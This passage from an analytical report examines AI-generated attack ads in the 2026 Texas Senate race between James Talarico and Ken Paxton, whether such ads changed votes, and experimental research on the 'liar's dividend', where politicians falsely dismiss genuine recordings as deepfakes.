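The Texas Senate race between the Democrat James Talarico and the Republican Ken Paxton, then the state's attorney general, produced the best-known ads. In one, an AI-generated Talarico draws on a Bible with crayons. Rogelberg describes it as a Paxton campaign ad with a fabricated monologue about God and gender, but Dale Leal reported that the script used remarks Talarico had once made. If Leal is right, some viewers may have turned against Talarico because of his real words, and an ordinary ad quoting them could have had the same effect.

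Hany Farid, the Berkeley specialist in manipulated media, called one of the clips "hyper-realistic" and noticed only a slight mismatch between sound and picture, according to The Slop, an anonymous news site. The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small, faint type in a bottom corner.

Nobody seems to have published how much sponsors spent on the Talarico fakes, or how many Texans saw them. Advertisers spent more than $112 million on the race between 8 and 27 September, but that total covers both sides' ads, with or without AI. Outside groups paid for 82.5% of it, while Paxton spent almost nothing apart from about $800,000 that he coordinated with the Republican Party. The outside groups had so much money that the fakes could have reached most of the state's voters.

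Talarico made the fakes an issue in his own ads. In one, he walked through a dim warehouse full of televisions playing the attacks on him. "No, I'm not a member of the Chinese Communist Party," he told the camera, adding that he didn't need AI because the truth about Paxton was bad enough. Another ad accused Paxton of "selling off Texas" to data centers and carried the label "Made by humans, not AI".

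These replies had drawbacks. Ridout warned that candidates may have to spend their time fighting misinformation instead of presenting their own plans, and an ad in which a candidate denies being a Chinese communist repeats the charge to people who may have missed it. But the replies also let Talarico present himself as the honest candidate, and they connected the fakes to data centers, which many Texans may have disliked already. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans and 63% of Republicans opposed building data centers in their area.

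Talarico won by almost 1.2 million votes. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) reports that he was the first Democrat Texans had elected to the Senate since 1988. Other Texas Democrats also did well that day, but not as well as he did.

| Texas contest, November 2026 | Democratic share (%) | Republican share (%) | Democratic lead (percentage points) |
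|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate (Talarico against Paxton) | 55.1 | 43.0 | 12.1 |
| Attorney general | 52.4 | 45.9 | 6.4 |
| Lieutenant governor | 51.7 | 45.6 | 6.1 |
| US House, all districts combined | 52.6 | 46.9 | 5.7 |

Paxton himself is a more obvious explanation for Talarico's extra six points than a backlash against the fakes. The Texas House had impeached Paxton in 2023, though the state Senate acquitted him, and he had just unseated the incumbent senator, John Cornyn, in a bitter primary. The Republican candidate for attorney general got about 253,000 more votes than Paxton, so many Republicans presumably voted for their party but not for him. Even if backlash produced the whole six-point gap, Talarico would have won without it, unless it also helped the other Democrats.

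The fakes could also have reduced Talarico's vote without anyone noticing. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that an advantage of 21 ordinary television ads per viewer adds 0.3 points to a candidate's vote share. If the Talarico fakes gave Paxton that advantage and worked about as well as ordinary ads, they reduced Talarico's lead by 0.6 points, and he would have won by 12.7 points without them.

### Whether the results show that the ads failed

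In September, Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it was unclear whether AI ads would bring out voters. After the election, NPR gave a firmer conclusion in the title of an article by Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The article's introduction also mentions the Republicans' heavy losses and Republican strategists' view that campaigns are still learning to use AI.

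A candidate's defeat is weak evidence that their ads failed. Suppose AI ads improved Republican candidates' margins by one point wherever they ran, in a year when the national mood cost those candidates eight points. A candidate who would have lost by four points without the ads would still lose, but by three. To measure the ads' effect, researchers would need to know how the same candidate would have done without them, which the election result doesn't show.

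The Democratic share of the US House vote in Texas rose by about 12 points between 2024 and 2026. That swing was large enough to hide a substantial effect of AI ads, and nobody could detect a half-point effect by looking at who won.

Comparing races that had AI ads with races that didn't wouldn't show whether the ads changed votes, because sponsors spend most where they think the race is close. For example, Republicans might run AI ads in 20 close contests and win eight, and run none in 100 safe seats and win 95. Their success rate would be 40% with the ads and 95% without them, even if the ads gained them votes in every contest where they ran.

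The bias can also make ads look more effective than they are. If a party stops advertising in races it expects to lose, its late ads will be concentrated in races it can still win. In late October, pro-Republican spending fell considerably in the Georgia and North Carolina Senate races, according to the Wesleyan researchers.

The losses are also weak evidence about AI in particular. Republicans outspent Democrats on Senate ads by $113 million in the second half of September, and most of that money must have gone to ordinary ads, which didn't prevent the defeat either. An AI ad could win votes without AI being the reason, so measuring the effect of AI itself requires comparing the ad with the same ad made with actors or real footage.

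A better study would use the borders between television markets. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border often have similar voters but get their broadcasts from different cities, so an ad may run heavily in one county and hardly at all in the next. Spenkuch and Toniatti studied ordinary presidential ads this way. Doing the same for 2026 would require knowing which ads used AI and where each one ran. It would also be hard to separate the effect of an AI ad from that of the sponsor's other ads in the same market, and online ads don't follow these borders.

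NPR's verdict may still be right, since most campaign ads have little effect and nothing in the results suggests that these ads were an exception. The results do count against the strongest fears. Talarico, whom NPR calls one of the election's most deepfaked candidates, did better than the rest of his party's ticket, which would be surprising if convincing fakes could reliably turn large numbers of voters against their targets.

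Republican strategists apparently don't plan to give up on AI. They have a reason to blame inexperience rather than the technology, since many of them had recommended it to clients. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, NPR's radio version of the story, Javaid (2026) adds that data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. This may not help much, because in experiments with chatbots, tailoring a message to the individual added very little to its effect.

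### Whether the ads hurt their sponsors

Voters say they strongly dislike ads of this kind. In October the AAPC Foundation, a nonprofit connected to American political consultants' professional association, published a survey of 1,568 likely midterm voters. Nearly all of them (95%) said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. About nine in ten called it "completely unacceptable" whether or not the video carried an AI label. When asked about a campaign using AI to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate, 84% objected.

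Disapproval this broad must include most Republicans. If they made up half of the sample, and everyone who didn't object was a Republican, nine in ten Republicans would still have objected. This is hard to reconcile with Ridout's suggestion that Republican voters are more relaxed about AI ads, unless they accept AI scenery and jokes but object to invented statements.

The survey measured what people find acceptable, though, not whether they would change their vote. A Republican who thinks the crayon ad was dishonest may still prefer Paxton to any Democrat. People who condemn such videos may also fail to recognise one, as most viewers in the Utah experiment did.

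An ad can also hurt both candidates, in which case it helps the one it hurts less. For example, if the crayon ad lowered a viewer's opinion of Talarico by three points and of Paxton by two, it helped Paxton slightly. Ridout said voters may absorb the misinformation in an ad even when they recognise it as AI, which fits the finding that deepfakes damage a politician's reputation among viewers who know they are fake.

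Democratic strategists expected a backlash, but their confidence is not evidence of one. Campaigns often test ads on volunteers before paying to run them, and Talarico's may have done so, but campaigns rarely publish the results. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes the closest thing to a public test, a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer human-made ads to AI-made ones. But this preference doesn't show which ads are more persuasive, because an attack ad can persuade people who hate watching it.

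An experiment on backlash would be fairly easy to run because the ads are already public. Researchers could show one group the crayon ad, another the ad followed by Talarico's reply, and a third a version that quotes the same remarks without synthetic footage, then ask everyone which candidate they would choose. The experiment couldn't affect the election now that it is over, but people who know that Talarico won might answer differently than voters would have in October.

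## Whether doubt about what is real changes how people vote

A voter who has seen a fake video of James Talarico defacing a Bible may be slower to believe a genuine video of a politician misbehaving. Persily considers this kind of doubt more dangerous than the fakes. In experiments, politicians who falsely called a true story fake kept more support than those who said nothing. But this tactic worked much better against written stories than against video, and nobody has shown that it changed an election result.

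### Calling a true story fake

The main evidence on the liar's dividend comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark.

In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others read a denial written by the researchers. One version of the denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true when so much information is misleading, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

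Among participants who read about the scandal, the first denial raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. The largest gain on any single question was nearly 0.3 points on a five-point scale, about six times the effect of an average campaign ad in 2016. But those ads were about well-known presidential candidates. For ethical reasons, Schiff and colleagues chose politicians who had left office, and opinions of a current candidate may be harder to change.

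Even people from the opposing party became more favourable to the politician, but on average they still rejected them, only less strongly, which wins no votes. Members of the politician's own party moved from neutral to supportive. In an election, a false denial would therefore probably help mainly by keeping a politician's own voters.

Every participant heard about a scandal, so the experiments don't show how much the scandals reduced support or how much of that loss the denials recovered. They also provide little evidence that denials work because they mention misinformation. In the one experiment that compared different replies, claiming misinformation did better than apologising by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead of 0.06 over a plain denial could easily be due to chance.

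Fact-checks may help. In another of the experiments, the gain disappeared when participants also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim, though it was only 0.08 standard deviations without the fact-check.

### Whether video is still hard to deny

In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the politician making the remark, and the politician then called the video a deepfake. Three of the four tests found no significant gain in support. In the fourth, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

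One possible reason is that deepfakes had become more familiar. In the first video experiment, 22% of participants had never heard of them, compared with 8% in the second. But the second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited people through a different survey platform. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which of these differences mattered.

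A newer experiment found a large effect on video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

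| Politician in the video | Leadership rating after apology (1–7) | Leadership rating after deepfake claim (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Dade Phelan, Texas | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Robin Comey, Connecticut | 3.01 | 4.07 |

The deepfake claim also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but that accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. Much of the rest may have come from the apology, which confirmed that the politician had done something wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the video without a response, so it can't show whether the false claim restored any support or merely avoided losing more through a confession.

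The participants were mostly students. They had little reason to know the politicians and could not vote for them. Video may offer less protection than it did, but the evidence is one positive result out of four in the American experiments and a small German study that made a different comparison. Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, so neither study shows how voters would react after the AI ads of 2026.

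### Uncertainty and trust in the news

Fakes might spread doubt even if no politician exploits them. Vaccari and Chadwick tested this in a 2020 study with 2,005 people in the UK, using a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. Some participants saw the full video, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is impersonating Obama. Others saw one of two shorter clips that ended before the reveal.

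When asked whether Obama had ever called Trump the name in the video, 16% of all participants said yes and 33% said they didn't know. The shorter clips left 35% to 37% of viewers uncertain, compared with 27.5% for the full video, but did not deceive significantly more people. The word "ever" in the question may have inflated the uncertainty, since participants couldn't know what Obama had said in private.

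People who were uncertain trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale, even after Vaccari and Chadwick adjusted for how much people had trusted it before. The average effect was tiny, although this finding is often cited as evidence that deepfakes erode trust. The shorter clips made about 8.5 more people in every 100 uncertain, so the uncertainty they caused lowered average trust by 0.085 × 0.175, or about 0.015 points. The clips had no measurable effect on trust in any other way.

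False denials did not measurably lower trust in the media either, compared with silence in the American experiments or with an apology in the German one. In one American experiment, trust was lower after a denial than after an apology, possibly because an apology confirms that the journalists were right. All these studies measured the effect of a single clip or statement, and none tested the effect of years of exposure, which is Persily's concern.

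### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

Public warnings about deepfakes can increase doubt without helping people identify fakes. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) showed 1,396 Americans a video of a fictional politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording of an actor and half saw a deepfake of the same speech. Some participants also saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

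The warning made people more suspicious of both videos. On a seven-point scale, belief that the video was fake rose by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 for the real recording, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 1,925 people watched genuine footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect "a woman's right to choose". Among people who saw no warning, 24% called the video a deepfake, compared with 35% of those who saw a warning. The warning also reduced by 14 percentage points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion. Someone who rejects a genuine recording may misjudge where a candidate stands, which is one way doubt could affect a vote.

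The effect is probably smaller outside an experiment. Viewers may take a warning placed directly above a video as a hint about that video, whereas most people hear about deepfakes on the news, long before they see a particular clip. Ternovski and colleagues also chose a Romney statement that would surprise people who knew his party.

Other kinds of education may work better. In a Conway Daily Sun article, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. General warnings add less, since people are already worried. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of respondents were concerned about AI being used to create fake content.

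### Politicians who blamed AI

In April 2023 a rival party released a recording of Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, apparently accusing members of his own party of corruption. He said the audio was an AI fake. Rest of World had experts test that clip and a second one for *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023). They judged the second clip authentic but were less sure about the first. Within weeks Thiagarajan lost the finance ministry and moved to a less powerful post. His denial did not fully protect him, though it may have helped him stay in the cabinet.

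The Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol also blamed AI for a leaked recording, arguing that his opponents could easily find samples of the speakers' voices. Investigations found the recording was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that most people whose reactions the researchers analysed rejected his claim. They thought AI could not yet produce the recording's inside jokes and local slang, a reason that becomes less convincing as the tools improve.

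In September 2025, Donald Trump said a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his team had indicated it was real, according to an Associated Press report cited in *CivicBench* (2026). The video was hardly a scandal, so few votes were at stake.

João Doria won the governorship of São Paulo in 2018, days after saying that a supposed sex tape of him was fake. Schiff and colleagues note that people still dispute whether the tape was authentic. If it was fake, Doria was telling the truth and did not benefit from the liar's dividend.

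Sometimes the public is the first to doubt a genuine recording. In January 2021, Trump supporters suggested that a genuine video of him conceding the election was a deepfake. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) confirmed that a clip of the actor criticizing the two Democratic politicians was real. The fact-checkers ran six detection tools and also traced the clip to a podcast from the previous year. Fact-checkers can often find the original source for a public appearance, but this is much harder for a secret recording of a private conversation.

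### What AI adds to an old excuse

Politicians denied genuine evidence before they could blame AI. In 2017 Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, dismissed recordings of him insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were genuine. Voters re-elected him in 2019. His re-election shows that a politician can survive such a scandal without a plausible AI excuse, but it doesn't show that he survived because of his denial.

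Claiming that a story is misinformation did not clearly work better than simply denying it, which supports the view that AI adds little. Schiff and colleagues offer another explanation: plain denials may work better now that people know how much misinformation exists. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

AI may matter most for recordings, which used to be harder to explain away than a written report. A simple calculation shows how AI could make them easier to deny. Suppose innocent politicians always deny a damaging recording and guilty ones deny it half the time. By Bayes' rule, if a voter initially thinks a share f of such recordings are fake, the chance that one is fake after the politician denies it is

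f ÷ (f + 0.5 × (1 − f))

If the voter thinks 1% of damaging recordings are fake, a denial raises the chance they give to this one being fake to about 2%, but if they think 20% are fake, the same denial raises it to 33%. The effect depends on how common the voter thinks fakes are, so alarming news coverage could help a liar even if real deepfakes are rare.

The excuse also becomes less useful if everyone uses it. If guilty politicians always denied genuine recordings too, the second voter would learn nothing from a denial. But that voter would still think a recording had a 20% chance of being fake, whatever the politician said.

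Vague accusations are harder to disprove than claims about a specific recording. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images but did not identify the images, according to *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026). He may have been right about some of them, but fact-checkers can't test his accusation without knowing which images he meant, and people may apply it to genuine footage.

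### From doubt to votes

Support for an accused politician is closely related to votes, and one question in the American experiments was directly about voting for the politician. But a false denial can rarely save more votes than the politician would have lost to the true story. As an invented example, suppose a genuine recording would make 6,000 of a candidate's voters switch to the opponent, and blaming AI keeps 1,500 of them. The candidate's margin is then 3,000 votes better than it would have been. If a plain denial would have kept 1,200 of those voters anyway, the AI excuse keeps only 300 more, which improves the margin by 600 votes. That could decide a very close race, but no study has measured these effects in a real one.

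A general loss of trust is much less directly connected to votes. Someone who distrusts all political video might stop voting, but might also ignore the news and vote for their usual party. Even if distrust keeps people at home, it changes the margin only if it affects one side's supporters more than the other's.

The fraud claims before Georgia's 2021 runoffs, which gave people a reason to think their votes would not be counted fairly, may have lowered turnout among Trump's supporters. Doubting whether a video is real does not give people that reason, and any effect on turnout would be hard to detect because distrust builds up over years and has many causes besides AI.
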